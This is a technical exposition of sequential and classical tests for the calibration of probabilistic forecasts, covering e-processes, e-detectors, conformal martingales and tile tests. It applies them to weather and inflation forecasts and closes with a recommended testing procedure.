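Any probability density q on the interval from 0 to 1 turns a PIT value z_t into an e-value, E_t = q(z_t), provided q is chosen before the outcome is known. If the forecast is calibrated, z_t is uniform, so the expected value of q(z_t) is the area under q, which is 1.

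Choosing q amounts to betting against the forecaster. The tester stakes one unit of money and receives q(z_t) units when the outcome arrives. With q(u) = 2u, for example, the tester bets that outcomes tend to be higher than forecast. A PIT value of 0.9 pays 1.8 units and one of 0.2 pays 0.4. If the forecasts are calibrated, the bet is fair and the tester cannot expect to gain from it.

Now suppose the tester starts with one unit and stakes the whole capital on every new forecast. After t forecasts the capital is

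M_t = E_1 · E_2 · … · E_t.

The tester may choose a new density each time, as long as it depends only on earlier PIT values. If one-step-ahead forecasts are calibrated, z_t is uniform whatever the earlier values were, so every bet is fair. The expected capital tomorrow then equals the capital today, which makes the capital a martingale. It is also an e-process, meaning that its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the tester decides to stop.

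### Why the tester may look at any time

The guarantee comes from an inequality that Ville published in 1939. If the forecasts are calibrated,

Pr(M_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

To prove it, fix a final date T and suppose the tester stops betting as soon as the capital reaches 1/α. Every bet up to then was fair, and holding money is also fair, so the expected capital at date T is still 1. The capital is never negative, and it is at least 1/α whenever the threshold was reached. Therefore

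1 ≥ (1/α) · Pr(M_t ≥ 1/α for some t ≤ T).

Multiplying by α gives the inequality up to date T. The bound does not depend on T, so it also holds without a final date.

If the forecasts are calibrated, the probability that the process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The tester can therefore check the process at any time and for any reason, including a suspicious run of outcomes, and reject calibration at the 5% level if it has reached 20, or at the 1% level if it has reached 100. The rejection remains valid if the process later falls. The reciprocal of the highest value so far is a p-value that is valid at every date.

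### Learning what to bet on

The best bet is the true density of the PIT values, because it has the highest average logarithm and so makes the capital grow fastest in the long run. That average is the divergence D(Π ‖ U) of the PIT distribution from uniform. If the forecast standard deviation is three quarters of the true one, the divergence is 0.101. The capital of a tester who knew the density would then typically grow from 1 to 20 in about 30 forecasts (ln 20 / 0.101).

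The tester does not know the density, however, and Arnold and colleagues show that no fixed choice is safe. If one looks for the beta density with the best guaranteed growth against every possible beta alternative, the answer is the uniform density, which amounts to not betting. They therefore learn the density from past PIT values, an approach that they trace back to Wald's work in 1947. For one-step-ahead forecasts the algorithm is:

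1. Wait for ten PIT values and set their e-values to 1.
2. Fit a beta density to all PIT values so far by maximum likelihood.
3. When the next PIT value arrives, evaluate the fitted density at it. The result is the new e-value.
4. Multiply the running product by the new e-value, and go back to step 2.

The beta density is

q(z) = z^(a−1) · (1−z)^(b−1) / B(a, b),

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total area 1. With a = b = 1 it is uniform. It is U-shaped if both parameters are below 1 and has a hump if both are above 1. Unequal parameters tilt it to one side. It can therefore represent the usual shapes of PIT histograms.

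Suppose the first ten PIT values are 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98. They lean towards the ends, and the best-fitting parameters are a = b = 0.588, with B = 2.49. If the next PIT value is 0.97, the e-value is

0.97^(−0.412) · 0.03^(−0.412) / 2.49 = 1.01 · 4.24 / 2.49 = 1.72.

The tester adds 0.97 to the data, fits the density again and waits for the next outcome. Three steps give:

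| Forecast | Parameters fitted to earlier values | New PIT value | E-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | a = 0.588, b = 0.588 | 0.97 | 1.72 | 1.7 |
| 12 | a = 0.597, b = 0.520 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 1.2 |
| 13 | a = 0.637, b = 0.562 | 0.99 | 3.10 | 3.6 |

The PIT value of 0.45 reduces the tester's capital by about a third because the fitted density is low in the middle. The value of 0.99 triples it. The product of 3.6 is still far below 20, so the evidence that the forecasts are too narrow is weak. Unlike a chi-squared statistic, the product depends on the order of the PIT values, since each bet uses only the values before it.

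The beta density can be zero or infinite at PIT values of exactly 0 or 1, which makes the fit fail. Arnold and colleagues leave these values out and set their e-values to 1. They reason that such values hardly matter if they are rare, and that if they are frequent, the forecasts are clearly wrong and no test is needed.

### The kernel version

A beta density cannot represent every shape, such as a hump near 0.3 with a spike at 1. Kernel density estimation can. It places a small bump of width w on each of the k earlier PIT values and averages them:

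q(z) = (1/(k·w)) · [K((z − z_1)/w) + … + K((z − z_k)/w)],

where K is the shape of the bump. Bumps near 0 and 1 spill over the ends of the interval, so Arnold and colleagues use a corrected version and rescale it to have total area 1. Without the rescaling, the bets might not be fair.

The estimated density q can be zero where no PIT value has yet fallen, and a single PIT value there would reduce the capital to zero permanently. To prevent this, the tester can hold back a share 1/t of the capital at step t, which changes the e-value from q(z_t) to 1/t + (1 − 1/t)·q(z_t).

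The beta version usually gathers evidence faster in small samples because it has only two parameters to estimate. The same idea works for ensembles, using ranks. With 21 possible ranks, the e-value for a new rank is 21 times the probability that a distribution fitted to earlier ranks assigns to that rank.

### Forecasts several steps ahead

For forecasts h steps ahead, the tester can again split the PIT values into h series and run a separate sequence of bets on each. The average of the h products has an expected value of at most 1 at any date fixed in advance.

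However, this average is not reliable if the tester can choose when to stop based on the data so far. In the earlier example of two-day price forecasts, a large rise today makes a high PIT value likely tomorrow, because tomorrow's forecast was issued yesterday. A tester who sees the rise can predict whether tomorrow's bet will win and use that prediction to decide when to stop.

Arnold and colleagues offer two ways around this. A tester who decides to stop can wait for the h−1 forecasts already issued and include their e-values. To use a threshold, the tester replaces each of the h products by its highest value so far, averages them, and rejects when the average reaches

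2.718 · ln(h) / α.

At the 1% level the threshold is 100 for one-step forecasts, about 300 for forecasts h = 3 steps ahead, 490 for h = 6 and 680 for h = 12. Longer horizons also make miscalibration harder to detect because the density has to be estimated separately for each of the h series, using only a fraction of the data.

### Weather forecasts at 22 German stations

Arnold and colleagues applied the kernel version to forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and rainfall at 22 German weather stations, 24, 48 and 72 hours ahead. The forecasts came from the European Centre's 50-member ensemble. Ensembles usually have biases and dispersion errors, so the researchers first corrected them with statistical models fitted to data from 2002 to 2008. They evaluated the corrected forecasts from 2009 to March 2014, which gave 1,855 to 1,896 days per station. They used the first year only to estimate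 the PIT density, so the betting started in 2010.

In a version of the test for ranks, the evidence against calibration of the uncorrected 24-hour ensembles passed 10^8 within 10 to 71 days of betting at every station and for every variable.

The e-process of the corrected 24-hour wind forecasts for Schwerin stood above 10^7 at the end of 2011 but ended near zero. The PIT histogram over the whole period was also close to flat, so the final results hid the earlier evidence of miscalibration. By Ville's inequality, the 2011 value is still a valid rejection of calibration, with a p-value of 10^−7. The rejection survives a Bonferroni correction for the study's 198 combinations of station, variable and horizon, which requires a value of 3,960 at the 5% level.

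The forecasts for Schwerin were biased throughout, but the bias changed direction at the end of 2011. By then the tester's capital had grown by a factor of 10^7 in about two years, or 0.022 per forecast in natural logarithms. A constant bias of about a fifth of a standard deviation would produce that growth. A tester could not have known in advance to cut the sample at that date.

At Helgoland, an island in the North Sea, the 24-hour temperature forecasts were often too low. The e-process rose in the first half of most years and stopped rising in the second half. When Arnold and colleagues estimated the PIT density for each half-year separately, they found the bias only from January to June. The statistical correction used separate parameters for April to September and October to March, but these periods did not match the timing of the bias. The plot of the e-process over time therefore suggested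 how to improve the correction.

The 48-hour rainfall forecasts for Mannheim had a constant fault. Their distributions were too narrow throughout, and the e-process climbed steadily to 10^5.

### Inflation forecasts for three economies

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied the method to monthly consumer price inflation. They used nine forecasting models, from simple benchmarks to machine learning, at horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. The one-month evaluation covered 470 forecasts for the United States, 305 for Switzerland and 175 for the euro area, with each series ending in April 2025. They bet with beta densities, treated a value of 100 as a clear rejection at one month, and compared the results with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the whole sample.

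The table shows some of their one-month results. The dynamic factor model summarises about 20 economic series by a few common movements. The Bayesian vector autoregression predicts these series jointly from their recent values, using prior assumptions to constrain its many coefficients. The distributional random forest builds its forecast distribution by weighting past observations.

| Model and economy | Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value | Highest value of the e-process |
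|---|---|---|
| Factor model, United States | 0.97 or 0.097 | 97,000 |
| Factor model, euro area | 0.815 | 1.9 × 10^7 |
| Factor model, Switzerland | 0.055 | 1.4 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression, United States | 0.307 | 5.7 × 10^30 |
| Random forest, United States | below 0.001 | 4.7 × 10^14 |
| Random forest, Switzerland | below 0.001 | 1.2 × 10^7 |
| Random forest, euro area | 0.004 | 113 |

For the US factor model, Grob and colleagues give a p-value of 0.97 in their discussion and 0.097 in their table of results. Either way, the test does not reject at the 5% level. The e-process reached the order of 10^4 during the 1990s, when the forecast distributions were too wide, and fell in the early 2000s, when they were too narrow. These two faults partly offset each other in the pooled histogram, so it looks approximately flat. The e-process rose briefly during the 2008–2009 financial crisis,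 when the forecasts were again too narrow. From 2010 the forecasts seem to have described the uncertainty well.

The euro-area factor model was close to calibrated for more than a decade, and its e-process stayed near 1. The e-process began to climb in late 2022 and reached the order of 10^7, because the forecast distributions for 2022 and 2023 were much too narrow. A test on the whole sample is unlikely to detect this. Even if all 24 outcomes from those two years had landed at the extreme ends of their forecast distributions, half at each end, the share of PIT values below any level would differ from its expected value by only about 0.07, which is below the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold of 0.10 for 175 forecasts.

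Grob and colleagues write that the sequential method detects such failures immediately. This overstates its speed for the factor model, since inflation had been surging since 2021. After ten years of calibrated forecasts, the fitted density was nearly uniform, so the first bets after calibration failed were small. Grob and colleagues also used data as published in 2025 instead of the figures available at the time, so their results only approximate what a central bank would have seen.

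An e-process can reach extremely large values such as 10^30 because a U-shaped beta density is very high close to 0 and 1. With a = b = 0.5, a PIT value of 1 − 10^−12, which corresponds to an outcome seven standard deviations above the forecast mean, multiplies the capital by about 320,000. In the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the same outcome counts as just one more high value. A few disastrous forecasts can therefore account for most of an e-process's growth. This is still legitimate evidence, because such outcomes should almost never occur if the forecasts are calibrated.

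The euro-area random forest is the opposite case. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test clearly rejects calibration, and the forecast distributions seem to have been too wide. The e-process rose early to 113, just above the threshold of 100, and then stayed below 1 most of the time. A tester who stopped at the first crossing would have rejected calibration, but the evidence is thin. About one false crossing would be unsurprising across 108 combinations of model, horizon and economy.

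The treatment of extreme values may explain part of the disagreement. For this model, 11 of the 175 PIT values (6.3%) were exactly 0 or 1, meaning inflation fell outside the whole forecast distribution. The e-process skips these values, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test counts them. By Arnold and colleagues' reasoning, 11 such outcomes are strong evidence against the forecasts without any further test. Testers who skip boundary values should therefore report how many there were.

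At longer horizons, the two tests are hard to compare. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes independent PIT values, but even ideal 12-month forecasts produce dependent ones, so its small p-values at that horizon are unreliable. The e-process accounts for the dependence but has little data, with only about 14 PIT values in each of the 12 euro-area series at 12 months. It still rejected the worst forecasts at that horizon, including those of the euro-area factor model, for which its value was on the order of 10^25.

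### Why a falling e-process does not mean that calibration has returned

Let Π be the current distribution of the PIT values, with density π, and let Q be the distribution with the density q on which the tester bets. Since ln q = ln π − ln(π/q), the average of ln q(z) over the possible outcomes is

D(Π ‖ U) − D(Π ‖ Q).

The capital tends to grow only if the PIT distribution is closer to Q than to the uniform distribution. If the forecasts are calibrated, D(Π ‖ U) is zero and the capital tends to fall. It also tends to fall if the forecasts are badly wrong in a way that differs from the bet.

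A falling e-process can be misleading because it may fall faster when a fault reverses than when it disappears. In the earlier example of a bias that changes sign, a tester who has learned the PIT density gains 0.112 in log capital per forecast during the first half of the year, and has a capital of about 500 million after 180 forecasts. If the bias then reverses and the tester keeps the same bet, log capital falls by 0.388 per forecast and the whole gain is gone within 52 days. That is almost three times as fast as if the forecasts had become calibrated, when log capital would fall by only 0.138 per forecast.

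The fall at Schwerin came from a new bias, and the pauses at Helgoland came from periods of good calibration. The process for the Swiss random forest fell briefly in 2017 and 2018. The forest's earlier forecasts had been too wide, so the fitted density had a hump, but its forecasts in those two years were biased. The process rose again once the fitted density had adapted.

To tell these cases apart, the tester has to look at the recent PIT values. Arnold and colleagues plot two densities for each period, one fitted to all earlier values and one to the values from the period itself. If the period's density is flat, the forecasts have probably improved. If its shape differs from that of the earlier density, the forecasts are now miscalibrated in a different way.

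Another weakness of fitting a density to all past PIT values is that it approaches the density of the pooled sample in the long run. If the faults of different periods cancel, that density is uniform, so the e-values approach 1 and the process gains no more evidence. The method can still detect such faults if the first bad period lasts long enough for the capital to reach the threshold. If the faults alternate every few days, the fitted density stays close to uniform.

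### Forgetting old data

The tester can fit the density to only the most recent PIT values, for example the last 100. The bets remain fair because the density still depends only on the past. If the direction of miscalibration changes, the values from before the change drop out of the fit within 100 forecasts.

The drawback is a noisier fit. A density with two parameters fitted to 100 values loses about 2/(2·100) = 0.01 per forecast on the logarithmic scale. This loss outweighs the gain from any fault whose divergence is below 0.01, such as a bias of less than about 0.14 standard deviations. If the forecasts are calibrated, it shrinks the capital by a factor of about 40 every year.

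A tester can also stay flexible by keeping several bets running at once. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses a rule called the Simple Jumper, which divides the capital among three accounts. One bets on low values, one bets on high values, and one does not bet. Before each new outcome, the tester takes 1% of every account and redistributes it equally among the three, so even an account that has been losing for years holds at least a third of a percent of the total. If the bias changes direction, the account that bets the right way can take over after the total has fallen by a factor of about 300, however large the earlier gains were.

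### Restarting with e-detectors

Even a flexible tester usually loses capital while the forecasts are calibrated. If its capital starts at 1 and shrinks by about 1% per forecast, five years of daily forecasts reduce it to about 10^−8. If the forecast standard deviation then drops to three quarters of the true one, the tester needs more than 200 forecasts to reach 20, compared with about 30 from a fresh start. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove for a related class of tests that the detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change.

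Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bet of one unit at every step and adding up the capital of all the bets. The sum is easy to update:

S_t = E_t · (S_{t−1} + 1), starting from S_0 = 0.

With the three e-values in the worked example, the sum is 1.7, then 1.9, then 8.9. A variant keeps only the most successful bet and replaces S_{t−1} + 1 with the larger of S_{t−1} and 1. This is a version of the CUSUM chart, which engineers have used since the 1950s to monitor production. Losses from the distant past no longer matter, because a recent bet starts with a full unit.

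The guarantee is weaker than Ville's. The tester adds one unit to the sum at each step, so for calibrated forecasts the expected sum when the test stops is at most the expected number of steps. If the tester raises an alarm when the sum reaches 1,000, the expected time until a false alarm is at least 1,000 steps. For daily forecasts, that is at most one false alarm every 2.7 years on average. A threshold of 20, which suits a single e-process, could produce one every 20 days. A false alarm will often come eventually, so the e-detector suits a forecaster who can investigate an alarm and carry on.

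A tester can keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below α by starting later bets with less money, so that all the stakes add up to one unit. Farran stakes 1/(t(t+1)) on the bet that starts at step t, so the bet that starts at step 1,000 must grow by a factor of about 20 million to raise an alarm at the 5% level. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas shrink the stakes more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/t. With these stakes and suitable bets, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change.

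Restarting a test recovers lost capital, but the bet remains outdated if its density still depends on all past PIT values. A tester who expects the miscalibration to change therefore also needs to drop old values or give them less weight. Simpler charts avoid this learning problem by requiring the user to specify a particular form of miscalibration in advance. One example is the CUSUM chart in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025), which monitors forecasts of yes-or-no events.

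### Testing for a change instead of for calibration

Some forecasters know that their distributions are slightly wrong and only want to hear about changes. Conformal test martingales serve this purpose. At each step the tester ranks the new PIT value among all those so far and computes

p_t = (rank − 1 + V)/t,

where V is a random number between 0 and 1. If the PIT values are exchangeable, the p_t are independent and uniform, whatever the distribution of the PIT values. The tester then bets against the uniformity of the p_t.

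How quickly the martingale detects a change depends on what it ranks. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then applied them to red ones. With a random forest and an alarm threshold of 100, the martingale detected the change after a median of 70 red wines when it ranked the signed prediction errors, and after 199 when it ranked PIT values. In some runs the martingale eventually stopped growing because it was ranking new red wines against a record that already included red ones.

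Farran's PITMonitor combines conformal ranks of PIT values with the shrinking stakes described above. Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated streams of forecasts from a neural network, each with 2,500 forecasts before a change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams, within the 5% limit, and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 forecasts for an abrupt change but 1,919 for one that spread in stages. ADWIN, a standard detector, was faster in every scenario and raised fewer false alarms, although it has no error guarantee for monitoring without an end date.

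PITMonitor tests for changes in the distribution of the PITs, not for calibration itself. Forecasts that are too narrow by the same factor from the first day raise no alarm, but a correction that makes them calibrated may raise one. As with Rossi and Sekhposyan's test, finding out whether calibration improved or worsened requires comparing the histograms from before and after the change.

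## Which test detects which failure

No single test has the highest power against every kind of miscalibration. Tests that pool the whole sample suit steady faults but miss faults that cancel over time. One way to compare the tests is to apply them to the same 1,000 one-day-ahead forecasts with the same faults.

### Five faults in 1,000 forecasts

Two of the faults last throughout the sample. In one, the forecast mean is off by 0.1 standard deviations, and in the other, the forecast standard deviation is 10% too small. The other three come from the forecaster who always issues the mixture of the calm and volatile distributions, and they differ in whether the market switches regime once, after 500 days, or every 50 days, or every 5 days. The table shows roughly how often each test rejects at the 5% level, according to large-sample approximations.

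| Test | Mean off by 0.1 | Spread 10% too small | One switch | Switch every 50 days | Switch every 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, four bands, whole sample | 69% | 63% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Berkowitz's test | 77% | 98% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Autocorrelation of (z − 1/2)², five lags | 5% | 5% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Largest break in the average of (z − 1/2)² | 5% | 5% | over 99% | about 30% | 5% |
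| Tile test, 25-day intervals, four bands | 13% | 12% | over 99% | 72% to over 99% | 5% |

Berkowitz's test detects a wrong spread much better than the chi-squared test does, because it uses the exact position of extreme outcomes. The chi-squared test groups PIT values into four bands, so it treats 0.001 and 0.24 alike. But Berkowitz's test checks only the mean, the variance and the first autocorrelation, so *Financial density forecasts* (2018) adds the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the Jarque–Bera test, which checks skewness and tail weight. Wu and Griffin check skewness and tail weight with the Doornik–Hansen test. They also use the Anderson–Darling test, which is related to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test but gives more weight to PIT values near 0 and 1.

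The autocorrelation test detects fast switching so well partly because the switches come at regular intervals. If regimes end at random and last five days on average, the test rejects about 80% of the time. Its performance also depends on using the right power of z − 1/2 for this fault.

The tile test is weak against the two steady faults because it spreads the same evidence over 120 degrees of freedom, compared with three for the whole-sample test.

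### How the interval length affects the tile test

Suppose a PIT value falls in band k with probability p_k instead of 1/K. The count in an interval of m forecasts then has variance m·p_k(1 − p_k) and an average deviation of m(p_k − 1/K) from its expected value. Adding the variance to the squared deviation, dividing by m/K and summing over the bands gives the average contribution of the interval to the chi-squared total:

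(K − 1) + (m − 1)·φ, where φ = K·Σ(p_k − 1/K)².

The first term is what calibrated forecasts contribute. In the two-regime example with four bands, each p_k differs from 1/4 by 0.072, so φ = 4 · 4 · 0.072² ≈ 0.083. If every interval lies within one regime, the total exceeds its null average by about 0.083 per forecast, or 83 for 1,000 forecasts, however long the intervals are. The excess is zero if every interval covers both regimes equally.

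Shorter intervals don't add to the excess, but they do add noise. With N/m intervals and three degrees of freedom in each, the total has a null standard deviation of √(6N/m). The excess measured in standard deviations is

0.083·N / √(6N/m) ≈ 0.034·√(N·m).

An excess of three standard deviations gives a power of nearly 90%, which requires N·m to be about 7,800. With 1,000 forecasts and 50-day regimes, the excess is 3.4 standard deviations for 10-day intervals and 7.6 for 50-day intervals.

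The last two columns below show the worst case, in which the tester's first cut makes as many intervals as possible straddle a switch.

| Interval length | Degrees of freedom | 5% critical value | Average total, cuts on the switches | Rejects | Average total, worst cuts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 341 | 375 | 88% | 358 | 73% |
| 25 | 120 | 147 | 200 | over 99% | 158 | 72% |
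| 50 | 60 | 79 | 142 | over 99% | 58 | under 5% |
| 100 | 30 | 44 | 29 | under 5% | 29 | under 5% |

Intervals of 50 days are the best choice if the cuts fall on the switches and useless if they fall 25 days away from them. The tester rarely knows where the switches are. If regimes last L days and intervals are no longer than that, a share m/L of the intervals contains a switch. An interval with a switch at a random point keeps a third of its signal on average. The share of the total signal that survives is therefore 1 − 2m/(3L), and the excess in standard deviations is proportional to

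√m · (1 − 2m/(3L)).

This is largest at m = L/2, when the intervals are half as long as the regimes and at least half of the signal remains wherever the interval boundaries fall. The tester usually doesn't know L either, so it makes sense to run the test at several lengths, as Zumbach does, and to correct for the number of lengths.

### One bad stretch or many

A tester could instead test each interval separately with a Bonferroni correction. In the earlier example, one of ten intervals of 100 forecasts has a bias of 0.3 standard deviations. Separate four-band chi-squared tests at the 0.5% level detect this fault about 33% of the time, compared with about 24% for the tile test. The tile test detects it less often because the nine good intervals add 27 degrees of freedom without adding evidence of the fault.

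If all ten intervals have a bias of about 0.19, upwards in some and downwards in others, the tile test rejects in about 90% of samples, while the separate tests find at least one bad interval in about 53%. The deviation in each interval is often too small to detect alone, but the tile test combines the evidence from all ten. The tile test is the better choice when a forecaster is often slightly wrong, and separate tests are better for detecting a one-time failure.

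Separate tests also lose power when they examine several quantiles of the same forecasts. For example, tests of how often outcomes fall within prediction intervals of several sizes overlap heavily, so a Bonferroni correction is stricter than it needs to be. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) replaces these tests with a single Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on "folded" PIT values, which measure only the distance from the middle of the forecast distribution. Folding removes the direction of the error, so the test can barely detect a small bias.

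### Why an e-process loses power when regimes alternate

An e-process that fits a beta density to all past PIT values gathers evidence at a rate that depends on the pooled histogram. Estimating the two parameters from t values costs about 1/t in log capital at the next step. With betting from the eleventh forecast onward, the log capital after N forecasts is therefore roughly

(N − 10)·D(Π̄ ‖ U) − ln(N/10),

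where D(Π̄ ‖ U) is the divergence of the pooled PIT values from uniform. For steady faults the first term grows in proportion to N and eventually wins. The e-process would typically reach 20 after about 600 forecasts if the spread is 10% too small, and after about 1,600 if the mean is off by 0.1.

With regimes of 50 days, the pooled divergence is large only at the start. By day 50 the capital is typically about 20 if the first regime is calm, and about 3 if it is volatile. During the second regime the tester is still betting on the pattern from the first, and loses capital. By day 100 the pooled histogram is even and the capital is about 0.1 or less. Each later regime makes up a smaller share of the data so far, so if the e-process doesn't reach 20 in the first regime, it is unlikely to do so later.

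Fitting the density to only the last W values helps if regimes are long. Just after a switch, the window still describes the old regime, and a short window makes the fit noisy. For small departures from uniformity, the average gain in log capital per forecast is about

0.093·(1 − 4W/(3L)) − 1/W.

For L = 500 and W = 64 this is 0.06, which is plenty. For L = 50 it is negative for every window, and it can be positive only if regimes last about 60 days or more. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the approximation understates the losses just after a switch. The tile test can detect regimes of 50 days because it examines each interval's counts after the fact, whereas an e-process must bet before each outcome.

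The argument also applies to recalibration, because the gain in log score from recalibrating a forecast equals the logarithm of the e-value from betting on the corresponding density. In Wu and Griffin's simulations with switching regimes, the largest gains came from the method that also used the shape of the current forecast, which is known before the outcome.

### Published comparisons

Arnold and colleagues compared e-values with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on 360 independent outcomes from a standard normal distribution. The forecasts were normal with mean ε and variance 1 + δ, where ε and δ each ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. They ran 5,000 simulations for each combination and stopped the sequential tests as soon as the e-process reached 20.

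The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had more power than the e-values against bias but less against dispersion errors. Beta densities generally did better than kernel estimates, though the gap narrowed in larger samples. Tests based only on the final e-value, ignoring any earlier peak, rejected less often than the classical tests. For ensembles of 20 members, e-values from a two-parameter distribution of ranks were more sensitive than the chi-squared test, but e-values from the raw frequencies of the 21 ranks had little power because the frequencies took too long to estimate.

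Every fault in this study was constant, so the study gives no evidence about miscalibration that changes over time. Arnold and colleagues found the kernel version more powerful than the beta version in their weather data, the reverse of the simulation results. They attribute this to different faults overlapping during the evaluation period, which often gave the PIT values a more complicated distribution than a single hump or U.

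Gordy and McNeil compared tests with and without a check for dependence. They simulated 65,536 samples of 750 days in which the PIT values were uniform but dependent, as one would expect from a bank that ignores changes in volatility. A test of the upper tail, between the 98.5% and 99.5% levels, rejected in 10.8% of samples. Adding the PIT values of the previous four days raised the rate to between 21.7% and 32.6%, depending on how they transformed those values. The fourth-power version was the best and rejected calibrated forecasts 6.7% of the time. The detection rates are all low, probably because the tests use so few of the outcomes.

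Checking for dependence can also reduce power. For one bank portfolio, no loss in 750 days reached the forecast's 98.5% level, so the forecasts were clearly too wide. The test without lagged values gave a p-value of 0.0026, but adding four lags raised it to 0.107. Because the sample had no tail losses, the lags left the statistic unchanged while increasing the degrees of freedom from one to five.

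In simulations by Rossi and Sekhposyan with 100 forecasts, the joint test had high power only against large changes. When the mean and standard deviation rose by a quarter and later fell to a quarter below their original values, it rejected in 16% of samples, compared with 12% for the test of average calibration and 19% for the test of constancy.

Zumbach writes that the tile test gives a "clearly more powerful" assessment of a forecast's dynamics than the lagged correlations in Zumbach's 2007 paper. The evidence for this is thin, because the preprint contains no simulation of power and no lagged correlations for the same data. It shows that the tile test strongly rejects forecasts from a simple trailing window, but the autocorrelation of the squares would probably reject them too, since volatility clusters.

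The tile test detects some faults more often than a test on the autocorrelations of z. Suppose a forecaster's bias is only 0.1 standard deviations but changes sign every 250 days. In 1,000 forecasts, a test on the first five autocorrelations rejects about 7% of the time, because each autocorrelation is only about 0.01. The tile test rejects about 43% of the time if its four intervals match the four phases of the bias. When strong regimes switch every five days, the autocorrelation test rejects more often than the tile test.

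Forecasters often run several kinds of test together. *Mixing it up* applied tests of uniformity, stability and independence to inflation forecasts. One model, a density regression, passed the uniformity tests at every horizon, but the independence test rejected all the models at the third horizon. That rejection is hard to interpret, because even ideal forecasts made several steps ahead can have dependent PIT values.

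None of these studies compares dependence tests, break-date tests, tile tests and sequential tests on the same forecasts.

### The tests side by side

| Test | Fix in advance | Detects | Misses | Information about timing | Horizons of h > 1 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared or Kolmogorov–Smirnov on the whole sample | Number of bands (chi-squared only) | Steady bias, spread and shape errors | Faults that cancel over time | None | Split into h series, or simulate the null distribution |
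| Autocorrelations of z and (z − 1/2)² | Powers and number of lags | Faults that persist from day to day, including short regimes | Steady faults; mild faults in long phases | How long faults persist, but no dates | Ignore the first h − 1 lags and widen the limits for the rest |
| Berkowitz's test | Nothing beyond the model | Steady bias and spread errors; a bias that changes sign | Alternating spread errors; shape errors that leave mean and variance intact | None | Split into h series |
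| Separate tests on fixed sub-intervals | Cuts, test and correction | One bad stretch that matches a sub-interval | Mild faults in many sub-intervals; regimes shorter than a sub-interval | Which sub-intervals failed | Allow for dependence within each sub-interval |
| Rossi and Sekhposyan's test | Levels, range of break dates, number of lags | Steady faults; one lasting change | Faults that alternate many times | A rough date for one change | Covariance estimate with enough lags |
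| Tile test | Bands and interval lengths | Faults that last at least as long as an interval, however often they recur | Regimes that alternate within an interval; mild steady faults when intervals are short | Tile counts show when and in which direction | Simulate overlapping forecasts |
| E-process | Betting rule and starting date | Steady faults; a long first phase of a changing fault | Short alternating regimes | Rises while the fault matches the bet | Run h separate products and raise the threshold |

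A forecaster can pass every test in the table and still issue distributions that a user could improve. Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2023), in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, treat uniform PIT values as only one consequence of auto-calibration. The unfocused forecaster has uniform PIT values but is not auto-calibrated.

### An order of use for five years of daily forecasts

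Suppose a forecaster has 1,250 one-day-ahead forecasts from five years of trading. The market switches between calm and volatile regimes every 125 days, but the forecaster doesn't know this and the forecasts ignore the regime.

1. **Choose the tests before looking at the PIT values.** A reasonable set has four tests: a four-band chi-squared test on the whole sample, tests on the first five autocorrelations of z and of (z − 1/2)², and a tile test with four bands and 25 intervals of 50 days. Gneiting and Resin stress that anyone who runs several calibration tests must account for their number. Running each at the 1.25% level keeps the overall rate of false rejections to about 5%.

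2. **Work out the null distributions for the forecasting method in use.** If the forecasts come from a 500-day trailing window, the band counts for the whole sample have only about 27% of the variance that the usual formula assumes. The usual chi-squared threshold would then be almost impossible to reach, so the forecaster should simulate the method on artificial data. For 50-day intervals the window hardly matters.

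3. **Run the tests.** In this example, the whole-sample test has no more than its usual chance of rejecting, and the autocorrelations of z look almost normal. The statistic for the squares averages about 130, against a threshold of about 14.5. The tile statistic averages about 156, against a threshold of 105.

4. **Read the pattern of results.** If only the whole-sample test rejects, the fault is probably steady, and one fixed correction may be enough. Here the whole-sample test passes and the squares fail, which suggests that the spread is wrong in ways that change over time. If all four tests pass, mild faults may remain. A steady bias of 0.1 standard deviations, for example, would escape the whole-sample test about 40% of the time.

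5. **Find out when the forecasts failed.** For each interval, subtract the count in the two middle bands from the count in the two outer ones. Calibrated forecasts give a difference near zero with a standard deviation of 7. In this example the average is −14 in calm intervals and +14 in volatile ones, so a plot of the 25 differences should swing between negative and positive every two or three intervals. Any one interval could mislead, but the pattern as a whole would not. If the plot showed a single lasting change instead, Rossi and Sekhposyan's test could give a rough date for it.

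6. **Correct the forecasts and judge the new version on new outcomes.** The obvious remedy is to let the forecast distribution follow recent volatility. The five years of data are no longer a fair test, because the forecaster has used them to design the correction. The forecaster should instead fix a betting rule and start an e-process with the next forecast. If the new standard deviation is still only three quarters of the true one, the e-process should typically reach 20 within about 60 trading days.

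7. **Add an e-detector for the long run.** The e-process loses capital during years of good forecasts, so an e-detector is better suited to permanent monitoring. With a threshold of 1,000, calibrated forecasts would cause a false alarm at most once every four years of trading on average.
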